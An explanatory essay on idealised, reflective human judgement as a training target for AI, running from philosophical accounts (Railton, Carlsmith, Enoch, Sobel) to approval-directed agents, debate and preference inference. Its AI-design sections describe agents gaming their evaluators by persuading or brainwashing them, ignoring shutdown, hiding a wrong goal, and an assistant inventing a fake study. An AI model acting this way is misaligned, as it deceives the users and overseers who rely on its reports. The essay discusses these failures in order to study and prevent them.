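### A craving for milk

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk. He is homesick and also dehydrated, which people often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, would want him to want clear liquids instead, even though Lonnie would find them distasteful.

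Brandt would probably reach the same advice in a slightly different way. If Lonnie pictured the effects of milk vividly and often, his craving would probably weaken, and he would want to drink something else. But a craving can persist even when a person knows it is harmful to satisfy. If this one did, it would pass Brandt's test and count as a rational desire, although a stronger desire to recover might outweigh it. Lonnie-Plus, by contrast, can wish that Lonnie didn't have the craving.

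This would be an easy case for Yudkowsky, much like Fred's boxes, because Lonnie would agree as soon as someone explained the problem. Firth's observer would presumably approve of anyone who handed Lonnie some water. But if there were only one bottle and a stranger needed it more, the observer would have no reason to favour Lonnie.

Under Rawls's account and HCH, the answer depends on whether Lonnie can learn the missing fact. He could bring all his moral judgements and principles into agreement and still choose milk. A tree of Lonnies would do better if one of them remembered reading about dehydration or could look up his symptoms. Otherwise, they might suggest he try different drinks to see which one helps.

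In Railton's story, the ordinary Lonnie makes this discovery by accident. He drinks the milk and feels much worse, then notices a 7-Up sign in a shop window. After several bottles and a night's sleep, he feels much better. Over several more trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without ever learning why they help. Railton thinks people often learn what is in their interest through this sort of trial and error, although he stresses that it is unreliable. Hindsight feedback relies on the same process.

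### Thirty years of prayer

The accounts lead to similar answers about the milk because the new fact changes only Lonnie's choice of means. They differ when a new fact would remove the reason for wanting something.

Suppose a woman named Miriam is sixty and has lived in a convent for thirty years. She spends most of each day praying for the dead because she believes that it eases their suffering, and nothing matters more to her. Assume for the sake of argument that the belief is false, and that the available evidence would convince her of this if she studied it long enough. She asks an assistant whether she should stay.

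Under Brandt's test, her desire to pray for the dead would probably disappear along with the belief. If she first loved prayer because a kind grandmother prayed with her, the therapy might also weaken that love, since it came from an accident of her childhood. Her pity for people who suffer might survive, in which case she might prefer to leave and nurse the living.

Railton's adviser, Miriam-Plus, could disagree. She doesn't hold the belief either, but she is advising a woman who does. Miriam's friends all live in the convent, and she would have to start again at sixty if she left. Miriam-Plus might want her to stay and go on praying, or to learn the truth while she still has time to do something else. Under Railton's definition, the answer depends on the facts about Miriam. The tenant's adviser took the tenant's ignorance into account by sending the tenant to a lawyer, but taking Miriam's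 ignorance into account could mean not telling her the truth.

Yudkowsky gives a similar example, in which Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to be free of hatred would keep growing even after he realised that celestial beings are a myth, and he counts that wish as part of Fred's volition. By the same reasoning, Miriam's volition could include relieving suffering but not praying for the dead. However, it might take years of argument to persuade her, which puts this volition at a considerable distance from her. Yudkowsky warns against acting on a guess about a friend's volition if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees.

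In HCH, Miriam might well keep her faith. Losing a faith often takes years, as one doubt builds on another, but each copy of Miriam starts as a believer and has perhaps a day. A copy who came to doubt could report her conclusion, but another believer would receive it and might reasonably distrust it. The tree's answer could still change if the case against the belief can be broken into short steps that each convince her. Otherwise, the tree will give a believer's answer, even though Miriam would have changed her mind after one long period of study.

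Rawls's process could end with Miriam keeping her belief about the dead or giving it up. The belief is not a moral judgement, and it may fit with all of her principles. In the wide version, she would have to consider serious arguments against her way of life, and she might answer them to her own satisfaction. If the belief were true, Firth's observer and Railton's adviser would know it, because they know every fact. But Miriam could be argued out of a true belief while seeking equilibrium, and so could her copies in HCH.

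Miriam might also refuse to let a version of herself without faith speak for her, however well informed. Yudkowsky adds that wishes should be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", so her refusal would count when the system decides which of her future selves to consult. Brandt and Railton set the same conditions for everyone, and Miriam's objection wouldn't change them.

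## Whether reflection gives one answer, and why it should count

Miriam's possible advisers disagree about whether she should stay in the convent, and so far nothing marks one of them as the right one to follow. *Idealising subjectivism* implies that there should be a right one. On this view, something is valuable for a person because she would value it after suitable reflection. Her verdict makes the thing valuable for her, rather than revealing a value that was already there.

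The view appeals to people who doubt that values exist independently of anyone's attitudes but still think people can be wrong about them. The 2006 blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* considers a simpler view, on which an act is wrong for you if you disapprove of it. On that view, nobody could be mistaken about right and wrong, so nobody could make moral progress and reflection would be pointless.

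Developers can use idealised judgement without accepting idealising subjectivism, for example by treating a reflective verdict as evidence of a person's interests. But a developer who makes that verdict the standard for good outputs has to answer several objections. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose best guess about ethics had been idealising subjectivism, raised three of them in 2021.

### Different routes to different verdicts

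One person might reach several verdicts, depending on how she reflects:

1. What a person values after reflection can depend on the order in which she learns things and the conditions under which she thinks about them.
2. Nothing marks one order or set of conditions as the correct one.
3. A standard has to settle which verdict counts.
4. So where her possible verdicts differ, idealised judgement gives her no standard.

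Ordinary lives suggest that the order in which people encounter ideas can affect what they value on reflection. Carlsmith imagines a man who meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. The man moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else, he might now care about quite different things. Full information might not remove the difference, because even if he eventually reads every book, the early ones may affect what he makes of the later ones.

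Carlsmith's example of a novel shows why it is hard to choose the correct conditions for reflection. The novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. The book looks like brainwashing to him now, but if he read it, he would think it had shown him a better way to live. He can't tell whether his ideal self should have read it.

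One possible test is that a method fails if it could have convinced him of anything at all, as a hypnotic pattern of pixels might. But the novel passes this test, because it works only through its content. Some attachments people are glad to have would fail it. For example, someone who loves her home town would probably have loved another if she had grown up there.

A subjectivist can reply that a vague standard can still be useful. Some people are clearly bald, although nobody can say exactly how many hairs make the difference. Carlsmith expects his possible reflective selves to disagree about a lot, but none of the remotely plausible ones would devote his life to eating bricks or torturing cats, so either life would be a mistake for him.

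A bolder reply is to bet that all ways of reflecting lead to the same answer. If they do, a person who ignores reflection loses a lot, and if they don't, no answer is better than any other, so she loses nothing by reflecting. One of Carlsmith's readers objected that this argument suits only people without firm values, because a committed altruist could lose something she thinks is worth fighting for to a process whose result is partly luck.

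### Values needed to choose the conditions

Carlsmith imagines a robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written its only goal, making paperclips, into a dedicated slot. They can make Clippy smarter or better informed and check that the goal in the slot hasn't changed. Humans have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, beliefs and habits that reflection is supposed to turn into settled values. Because those values aren't settled beforehand, nobody can choose a form of reflection by checking that it preserves them.

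The conditions for reflection have to come from somewhere else. Carlsmith considers three sources and finds problems with each:

- *Facts alone.* Learning more facts seems the least controversial improvement. But facts don't settle how much weight a simple principle should have against a strong intuition, or why a person should decide in a calm mood and not a passionate one.
- *The person's present values.* Yudkowsky's rule that people's wishes about the process should count draws on this source. But a person may be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else, and a group that disagrees about voting methods can't settle the matter by voting. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. If her wish wins, somebody has to explain why a desire about desires has more authority. Her present views about how to reflect would also be beyond criticism.
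- *The values she would have after reflection.* This is circular, because she would first have to know which kind of reflection. It isn't enough that a process satisfies the person it produces. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would be glad of the brainwashing.

Adding more checks doesn't help, because there is no natural place to stop. If ten copies of a person could think for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think for a billion. Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number.

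The most practical reply is to improve the judge in small steps. A person could begin with a night's sleep, then add a free day, a library and some well-informed friends. After each step, the person, now better placed to judge, decides what to add next. A reader who suggested this to Carlsmith thought it would fix the most obvious problems with someone's situation. The reader accepted that even these steps involve value judgements, and that once the obvious steps run out, people still face the hard question of which reflection is best. The tenant's day with the lawyer is an early step that she would have approved in advance, but Miriam might refuse even the first step if its purpose was to test her faith.

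### Deciding without another self to consult

Suppose Miriam should do whatever she would do with full information, and suppose she then gets it. She asks herself what to do. The answer is still whatever a fully informed Miriam would do, but she is now that Miriam and hasn't decided. Carlsmith calls this problem *passivity*, because a person who only ever tries to match another self never learns to choose. The objection can be put like this:

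1. If a reflective self sets the standard, a person's task in every choice is to match that self.
2. The reflective self has nobody left to match, so at some point she has to decide without a standard.
3. If she may decide in this way, the actual person may too.
4. So the reflective self's verdict doesn't bind the actual person.

Carlsmith illustrates the choice with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of complex patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. He warily compares these patterns to happiness but thinks they probably aren't conscious. The present Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe warns that this would be a dreadful mistake but can't explain why in terms the present Joe would understand. The present Joe would agree if he became galaxy Joe,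 but he still has to decide how much that should matter to him now.

Carlsmith is more willing to trust a ghost version of himself that is not much cleverer than he is but can travel anywhere in space and time and see how his actions affect other people. If this ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. His trust fades when he imagines ghosts who build a civilisation and become steadily stranger.

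He concludes that a person has many possible advisers, none of whom has final authority. People can still make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can still choose how far to defer to different kinds of reflection. He thinks this view is closer to existentialism than to a substitute for objective values. On this view, a correct prediction of what Miriam would choose after reflection is one more thing for her to consider.

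Carlsmith notes that the circle doesn't arise for attitudes people don't decide to have, such as desires. A fully informed diner doesn't have to work out which dish she likes. Passivity is therefore most troubling where a choice helps to make someone who she is, as Miriam's would. His conclusion also raises a problem, because if nothing guides the final choice, it is hard to explain why it isn't arbitrary. Carlsmith points out that such choices don't feel like picking between identical items, but admits he has no worked-out account of them.

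### Comparing lives from one viewpoint

In the mid-1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether anyone could have full information in the first place. Suppose the best life for Miriam is the one she would prefer if she knew what every life open to her would be like. Their case against this idea is roughly as follows:

1. A description isn't enough to know what some lives are like. A person has to live them, or at least share the outlook of someone who does.
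2. Some of these outlooks exclude each other.
3. So no single viewpoint can take in all the lives she might lead.
4. Without such a viewpoint, there is no fully informed preference to determine which life is best for her.

Miriam's life in the convent depends on her certainty that prayer helps the dead. A woman who has also lived for thirty years without faith can't simply add that certainty to what she knows. If she lived the lives one after another, each would affect how she experienced the next. Somebody could erase her memories between lives and restore them all at the end, but she would then look back on the convent as a former sceptic.

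Rosati also doubted whether a person changed this much would have any authority over the original. Carlsmith raises a similar worry by asking what an ant would value if it had full information. We could perhaps imagine turning an ant into something that knows everything, but it is unclear why the resulting creature's values should count as the ant's.

The natural reply is to require less information. Someone choosing between two televisions needs to know only about those two, and she can learn about them without becoming a different person. Even Miriam might need to compare only two or three lives, in the respects that matter to her. But if she makes each comparison from a separate viewpoint, she might prefer the convent to nursing, nursing to teaching, and teaching to the convent. No life would then be best for her, even though every comparison was well informed. Limiting the information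 therefore works for most everyday questions but might not give a complete ranking of lives.

### Reasons to improve the judge

Sobel doesn't reject subjectivism. Asarnow, in *Review of David Sobel, From Valuing to Value*, describes him as both a stalwart defender of it and a critic. His defence includes a reply to a challenge from Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, who asks what reason a subjectivist could have to improve the judge at all:

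1. People normally improve a judge's conditions so that her verdicts will track the truth more reliably.
2. Subjectivists deny that verdicts about value track an independent truth.
3. So they need some other reason to prefer idealised verdicts to actual ones, and there isn't a good one.

Enoch compares the judge to a watch. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be right and charging the battery would achieve nothing.

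Enoch considers other reasons for idealising desires. One is that idealised desires give more plausible answers than actual ones, but he replies that many other theories could be designed to give the same answers. Another is that people try to imagine an option fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that its value is there to be discovered. He concedes that subjectivists are better placed if they openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, says that many leading subjectivists had proposed this.

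Sobel's main reply is that idealising gives the person an accurate understanding of the option she is judging. He compares it to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between flavours, keep her equally hungry for each one and vary the order, in case toothpaste spoils the first taste. They only have to make sure that she is responding to the ice cream itself. They can do this without knowing which flavour ought to win, and there may be no fact about that apart from her liking. Sobel also doubts that subjectivists chose full information to get the answers they wanted, since it is very hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

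This reply works well for the tenant. She approved of advice that would get her out of her contract, but the advice she had received wouldn't do that. But the reply justifies only some kinds of idealisation. To understand an option accurately, a judge needs facts and perhaps a vivid imagination. The judge doesn't need the impartiality of Firth's observer or the better character that Yudkowsky would add, so anyone who includes these has to defend them separately.

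Enoch answered Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how many roles idealisation can play in a subjectivist theory. He thinks subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

### Values with an evolutionary history

Reflection has to start from values that people already have, and natural selection helped to shape them. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask whether this makes human preferences a poor target for AI. They give an example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that she took a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has a good reason to hold it. *Evolutionary debunking arguments* treat natural selection like the pill:

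1. Natural selection significantly shaped human values.
2. Natural selection doesn't track moral truth.
3. So people aren't justified in holding those values.

Philosophers disagree sharply about these arguments. Dale and Saad think developers should consider them anyway, because even an unsound argument can reasonably make people less confident in their values.

Some of the arguments are local, meaning that they target particular values, such as the desire for retribution or a bias towards our own species. Reflection might deal with these, since a person could learn where a value came from and give it up. But local arguments can spread to other values. Dale and Saad warn that an AI system trained to discount speciesism because of its tribal origins might also discount people's special concern for their friends and families.

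A global argument targets all moral values at once. In its most ambitious form, it also rules out any path from people's present values to better ones, so reflection couldn't correct them. A developer couldn't avoid the problem by trying to have an AI system follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, because the decision to do so would rest on a value judgement that the argument also undermines. Dale and Saad consider global arguments the least plausible kind. If accepting an argument would mean giving up so many beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject it.

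Subjectivists can reply that if moral facts depend on people's attitudes, there is no independent truth that our evolved attitudes could fail to match, just as the history of table manners doesn't show that people are wrong about which fork to use. Dale and Saad doubt that this protects every value. Someone who thinks wasting food is always wrong might drop the belief on reflection once she understood how it evolved. If so, she is mistaken by the subjectivist's own standard. This seems right, but it makes debunking part of reflection, not a reason to distrust reflection. Dale and Saad also point out that subjectivism is itself a theory about morality that evolved minds came up with, so it could be open to the same doubt.

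People who believe in independent values can easily answer Enoch by explaining why a better-informed judge matters, but this challenge requires them to explain how evolved judges could detect those values. People who deny such values avoid this challenge but still have to give Enoch a reason to idealise. Sobel's reply provides one without assuming that anything independent exists for the judge to detect.

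### Reflection that goes wrong

Even a sound process of reflection could fail in practice. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argues that this makes it harder for AI to turn out well:

1. A good long-term future requires right answers to many philosophical questions that are hard for people to answer.
2. Every known way of getting those answers could easily fail.
3. So something will probably go wrong along the way, even if the rest of AI development goes well.

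Dai lists five possible ways. People could solve the important problems first and program in the answers. They could work out how good philosophical reasoning works and program that in. They could have AI systems learn that reasoning from humans. They could halt technological progress before colonising space and reflect for thousands or millions of years. Or AI systems could stay under their users' control and keep those users safe while enough of them eventually solve the problems.

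Dai suspects that human values can break down in unfamiliar situations, as machine-learning systems often do. AI systems that can out-argue champion debaters might also corrupt people's values, deliberately or by accident. A careful assistant would ask its user when it was unsure what she wanted, but that isn't safe if the question itself could change her values. Reflection can also stop too early. Carlsmith describes people who would choose to lock in certain beliefs and never hear the evidence against them.

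A reader of another of Dai's posts took the opposite view, that reflection itself is the danger. If a grand theory of society implies that a whole class of people must die, the reader would rather people trusted their gut feeling that this is wrong. An account of reflection that gives such feelings no weight would remove this protection against such theories.

Several replies to *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* are more hopeful. One commenter noted that quantum electrodynamics became extremely precise even though physicists never resolved all its mathematical problems. Another suggested that a pretty good future may need far less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai agreed there is a significant chance of this but didn't want to rely on it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, hoped that cautious overseers could postpone dangerous questions while AI systems helped them study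 how values become corrupted. Dai replied that people who don't understand what makes philosophy good couldn't tell whether an AI system was helping them or leading them astray.

How well AI systems will do philosophy is still an open question. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that philosophical answers are generally impossible to verify, but thinks it reasonably likely that AI systems can learn to do philosophy well. Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, have discussed how selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre, which is the problem of observed approval again, on questions where the answers can't be checked.

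### Verdicts that all reflection shares

Suppose a student asks an assistant for a published study on whether school uniforms improve attendance. The assistant invents an author, a title and a journal, and she clicks the thumbs-up. She would reject this reply as soon as she learned that the study doesn't exist, whether she learned it from a librarian or from a tree of copies of herself, and whether or not she had read the Stoics first.

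The objections hardly affect this verdict. She doesn't have to live another life or choose between rival ideals of character. Whether the study exists is an independent fact, so even on Enoch's comparison with the watch, she has a reason to look it up. She made an ordinary mistake about how to get what she wanted, and Carlsmith's conclusion still allows for mistakes of that kind. The verdict does depend on her purpose, since a novelist who had asked for a fictional bibliography would have no complaint.

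More generally, let $J_i(y)$ be a person's verdict on an output $y$ after a form of reflection $i$. All plausible forms of reflection agree that $y$ is worse than $y'$ if

$$J_i(y) < J_i(y') \quad \text{for every plausible } i$$

This ranks some pairs of outputs and leaves others unranked. If the verdicts are on one scale, the gap is a range instead of a single number. The table uses invented ratings out of ten.

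| Reply | Rating on the day | Ratings after different forms of reflection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented study for the student | 8 | 1 to 2 | 6 to 7 |
| Confident yes to the tenant | 9 | 1 to 3 | 6 to 8 |
| Comforting reply to the grieving son | 9 | 4 to 9 | 0 to 5 |
| Advice to Miriam to leave the convent | 2 | 1 to 9 | −7 to 1 |

The student and the tenant clearly overrated their replies, though by how much is uncertain. The grieving son may have overrated his or judged it correctly. In Miriam's case, even the direction of the error is unknown. Reflection can also settle one part of a question and leave another part open. If the assistant falsely told Miriam that her order forbids anyone over sixty to leave, every version of her would reject that claim, but they would still disagree about whether she should go.

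The test resembles the rule that gave every version of Sam a veto. That rule blocked too many actions, but requiring agreement is less restrictive when the aim is to identify errors, because a split verdict leaves the question open. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a verdict is right, since all of a person's reflective selves might share an evolved bias. Such a bias matters much more for moral questions than for whether a study exists.

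Somebody still has to decide which forms of reflection are plausible. If brainwashing were included, hardly any verdict would be the same under every form, and excluding it is itself a value judgement. But the student would reach the same verdict under any form of reflection that lets her learn the facts and leaves her still wanting a real study. Miriam's advisers disagree even when the list includes only accounts that philosophers take seriously. A perfect prediction of what each adviser would tell her wouldn't determine which one to trust, and Miriam has a better claim to make that choice than a developer does.

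## Designing systems to aim at considered judgement

A developer can handle replies like the one with the invented study without settling the philosophical questions about reflection, because the student would reject such a reply as soon as she knew the facts. To aim training at that later judgement, the developer could train a system to predict it, adjust for known mistakes in the student's clicks, or help her judge better before she clicks.

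| Approach | What the developer changes | What it could reduce | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict considered judgement | The verdict the system aims for | Errors in the many cases nobody has time to examine | Enough examples of considered judgement |
| Correct for mistakes | The way training interprets ratings | Errors that follow a known pattern | An accurate model of how people err |
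| Improve the evaluator | The ratings themselves | Errors from too little time, skill or information | Helpers that inform more than they mislead |

All three work on evaluator error. They do little about stand-in error, the difference between the best judgement people can supply and idealised judgement.

### Acting on predicted approval

The *approval-directed agent* that Christiano described in 2014 makes each decision as follows:

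1. It lists the actions it could take now.
2. For each action, it estimates the rating from 0 to 1 that its overseer would give after considering the action at length.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.
4. Afterwards, the overseer may rate some of the actions, including ones the agent didn't take, and the agent improves its predictions.

An assistant built this way would predict what the tenant would think of each reply after her day with the lawyer. It has seen only one clause, so it would have to allow for the conditions that the other pages might contain. Asking for the rest of the contract would then probably get a higher expected rating than a confident yes. But this works only if the ratings in the last step come from people who thought at length, because the assistant would learn to predict hasty judgements if it were trained on them.

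The overseer also has to use the rating scale carefully. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, the crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour has 0.999, so the agent takes the detour.

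In a later essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano gives a more general version. The agent picks the action $a$ that maximises $V(a)$, the extent to which its operator would consider $a$ a good action "upon reflection". He compares this with a goal-directed agent, which has a function $U$ that scores possible futures and picks whatever leads to the best one. He claims several advantages for approval:

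- *It needs less reflection.* To score a whole future, which might last billions of years, people might first have to become much wiser and settle what kind of society they want. To judge an action, they need to know only what the agent knows. Suppose the agent must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer doesn't have to find out where the diamond is. He only has to work out which box is the better bet on the agent's evidence.
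- *It accepts correction.* An agent might calculate that it could learn a user's preferences best by taking his brain apart. A goal-directed agent needs some special reason not to do this, whereas an approval-directed agent can easily predict that the user wouldn't approve. The same goes for ignoring an instruction to shut down.
- *Mistakes do less damage.* If an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, the agent behaves half-heartedly and somebody notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a motive to hide the problem.

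The drawback is that the agent's decisions are only as good as those of the weaker party, whether that is the agent or its overseer. In chess, for example, the agent plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones.

Christiano also accepts that training limits how much reflection an agent can aim at. People have to do the reflecting to produce the examples, so he imagines them working with AI assistants for about a week. He calls it a big open question whether that would leave them well enough informed. But a short period has one advantage, because thinking for a very long time might change what people care about, while their answers after a few hours at a desk are unlikely to be so strange.

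### Learning what "at length" means

In an online discussion of the proposal, one commenter doubted that it was much more robust than learning a person's values directly, because the agent would still have to learn what it means to consider something at length and model the person doing the considering. Another commenter replied that developers could train the predictor on examples in the ordinary way, and that somewhat wrong predictions would make the agent perform worse but probably wouldn't make it work against people.

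The reply is fair for questions like those in the training examples. If a hundred tenants have each spent a day with a lawyer, a model can learn what such tenants tend to conclude. But developers may want more reflection than anyone has supplied. Examples of verdicts after an hour and after a day don't determine what people would say after a year, and Sam's year of conversations shows how much can depend on what happens in between. The examples also don't distinguish what a person would think if he understood the question from what he would say after a day, and the two differ whenever a day isn't enough. The same ambiguity lets a human simulator pass for an honest reporter in the vault problem.

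### The objection to optimising a judge

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to any agent whose main aim is a high score from an evaluator, however good the evaluator is. He imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a boy who cares about working hard, or one who cares about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard.

While the boys are young, they behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and the second boy's model of her gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher, so he starts spending time near the gym. As he gets much cleverer, he finds more of these quirks, and eventually an argument so persuasive that she would give him an extremely high rating without any schoolwork. The first boy has no reason to look for such an argument, because it wouldn't help him work hard.

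Turner criticizes how a finished agent makes decisions. He doesn't object to developers using a grader during training to produce an agent that cares about the intended goal itself. He expects a powerful enough search to defeat even a grader for planting flowers, so he doesn't think the problem comes from the complexity of human values. He argues that even if the evaluators were enhanced humans who thought about each plan for 5,000 years, some long sequence of actions would impair their thinking and make them stop early and give an enormous score.

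Selection still affects an agent that predicts considered judgement, though the effects can be weaker. In the earlier model with normal errors, the best of 100 outputs had 1.77 points of quality and 1.77 points of error. If longer consideration halves the typical size of the error, the best of 100 has about 2.24 points of quality and 0.56 of error. That is a large improvement, but the error still grows as the number of outputs increases, and with heavy-tailed errors the improvement could disappear.

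Readers of Christiano's essay had made a similar point about brainwashing. One imagined an agent that shows every possible plan to a simulated overseer with a dial, and so finds a plan that brainwashes him into turning the dial up. The reply was that this requires searching over whole sequences of actions, and that an agent that submits one small action at a time has much less room to construct something so persuasive. Christiano also suggested that the agent run an internal calculation only if the overseer would approve of running it. Such an agent wouldn't look for errors in the overseer's ratings, since he would disapprove of the search.

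Another reader thought this only moved the errors down a level, because the overseer could also misjudge the calculations. The best available answer is that the overseer should be smarter than whatever generates the options. Turner doubts that helps, because he thinks the common assumption that checking a plan is easier than making one fails when the planner knows how the plan will be checked and wants a high mark. His preferred alternative has a related weakness, because training can reward behaviour that the grader wrongly rates highly even if the agent never searches for the grader's mistakes, as happened with the robot hand.

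### Pride as a model for machines

In a 2026 post, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, defends approval-directed agents without relying on Christiano's later plans for building them. Byrnes thinks those plans, which use AI helpers to strengthen the overseer, wouldn't produce very capable systems. But he thinks human pride shows the underlying idea can work.

Byrnes imagines a man called Alex who admires Hugh, and Hugh values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, but he doesn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. The trick would impress the future Hugh, but Alex judges his plans by what he imagines the present Hugh would say about them, and the present Hugh would be appalled. An agent that evaluates plans in this way has no incentive to change the overseer's mind, because it judges them by the overseer's present views. Byrnes points out that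 people sometimes act on this kind of pride even when they are sure nobody will find out.

Byrnes says he has no complete plan and describes two problems. A machine would need a learned stand-in for Hugh, which might not match the real Hugh. And if the machine is inventing futuristic nanotechnology, Hugh's opinion of technical ideas he can't understand won't help.

A commenter asked what would correct an imagined admirer whose approval drifted away from what is good, since real people can at least object. They also suggested that some people may do more good than harm partly because their intelligence is limited, and that developers won't keep AI systems limited in that way. Byrnes replied that even a few people who act on this motive show that a brain can have it, which is enough reason to study how it works. That seems right, but pride prevents only some failures. It can stop Alex from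 manipulating Hugh, but not from following a plan that the imagined Hugh approves of by mistake.

### Why behaviour doesn't separate wants from mistakes

Instead of asking a system to predict better verdicts, a developer could take the verdicts people already give and remove the mistakes, but she would have to know which parts are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that she can't identify them from behaviour alone.

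The tenant preferred a confident yes to a careful reply. Here are four explanations:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| The confident yes | She picks what she wants most |
| The careful reply | She picks what she wants least |
| Neither more than the other | She picks the yes out of habit |
| Advice that is legally correct | She picks whichever reply sounds more certain |

All four explanations predict the same click. Most people would choose the last one, but the click doesn't support it over the others. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because someone could extend each explanation to cover everything she does.

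Formally, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what she wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour. Her behaviour in every situation is a policy $\pi$, and an explanation fits if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function fits a person's behaviour when paired with some planner. If the developer knows nothing about the planner, then whatever the system does, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and under which the system's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

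Preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do when too many fit, favours the wrong ones here. Any pair of planner and reward has to contain enough information to reproduce a person's behaviour. The explanation that she always picks what she wants contains hardly anything else, while a sensible explanation is longer because it must also describe her biases. A sensible explanation can also be turned into its opposite with almost no added length, by reversing everything she wants and having her choose as if she wanted the reverse.

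A developer therefore has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. This may be workable, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they already share many of these assumptions. It is easy to accept, for example, that a person who asks about her contract wants a true answer. Asking the tenant again after her day with the lawyer also requires an assumption, because her second verdict is just another piece of behaviour until someone decides that it has more authority than the first.

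### Small errors in a model of the person

In practice, developers use the Bradley–Terry formula without thinking much about its assumption that people usually pick what they prefer and sometimes slip at random. In her talk *Optimized Misalignment* (Dragan, 2023), Anca Dragan, who was then leaving Berkeley temporarily to lead AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, called this model of human choice useful but "completely wrong".

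*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives an example of how inferring preferences from choices can fail. A shopper buys the product with flashy packaging because she has no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't know this concludes that she likes flashy packaging. In extreme cases, a learner that is wrong about which options a person had can move towards the opposite of what that person wants.

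*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a similar problem with short-sighted people. A simulated person on a grid walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too many steps away for her to consider. A learner that assumes she considered both infers that the nearby reward is almost as good. In these simulations, using the wrong model of the person made the learner's inferences far worse than the irrationality itself did. With the right model, some irrational behaviour even made it easier to infer what people wanted.

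*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that some small errors in a model of human behaviour can make the inferred reward, and so the estimate of what people want, arbitrarily wrong. Suppose an assistant keeps offering to bake someone a cake. People who dislike cake refuse 90% of the time, and people who love baking refuse 91% of the time because they want to do it themselves. The developer's model is correct except that it puts the bakers' refusal rate at 93%. When a keen baker refuses 91% of offers, the closest match in the model is someone who dislikes cake.

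Hong and Bhatia also identify assumptions that rule this out. The main one, as Dragan explains it, is that people's behaviour is *log-concave* in the reward. This means that a plot of the logarithm of a choice's probability against how much the person wants something never bends upwards. No choice can then be likely at both extremes and unlikely in between, as refusing cake was. Under these assumptions, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so every improvement in the model lowers the maximum error in the inferred reward.

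Dragan thinks the condition probably doesn't hold for real people, but nearly does. She concludes that better models of people will likely give better reward models, although she says her own years of work on such models have brought only a little progress. Developers can still correct for individual mistakes that they understand well. Modelling what evaluators believe about hidden events is one such correction, and the penalty on agreement is another.

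### Three kinds of help

Developers don't need to model people's mistakes if they can prevent them. Hindsight feedback does this by showing evaluators the consequences before they judge, but many judgements must be made before the consequences are known. Researchers have proposed several ways for AI systems to help evaluators in these cases.

In *amplification*, a person answers a hard question by dividing it into parts and giving them to copies of an AI system. Developers train a new system to produce the combined answer directly. This system then helps the person with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. Amplification is a way to approximate HCH with real people, and it also gives approval-directed agents an overseer who becomes more capable as they do. The person and her helpers need to be only a little better at judging than the agent they oversee, provided the agent has no information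 hidden from them. Errors could build up over the rounds, and the method doesn't help with a question that doesn't divide well.

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. If one system told the tenant she could leave, the other could quote the condition about unpaid rent, and she would only need to check that page. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

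An *AI critique* is a simpler method in which a model lists the faults in an output before a person rates it. For example, it could tell the tenant that the assistant never asked whether other clauses limit the one she pasted. The person still has to decide whether each fault is real.

Mathematical guarantees for debate have tended to treat human judgements as correct by definition and use as few of them as possible. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) is more realistic, though it covers a related setting rather than debate itself. Its guarantees depend on how often a check would pass a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Someone has to measure both rates for each application, so experiments with people are still necessary.

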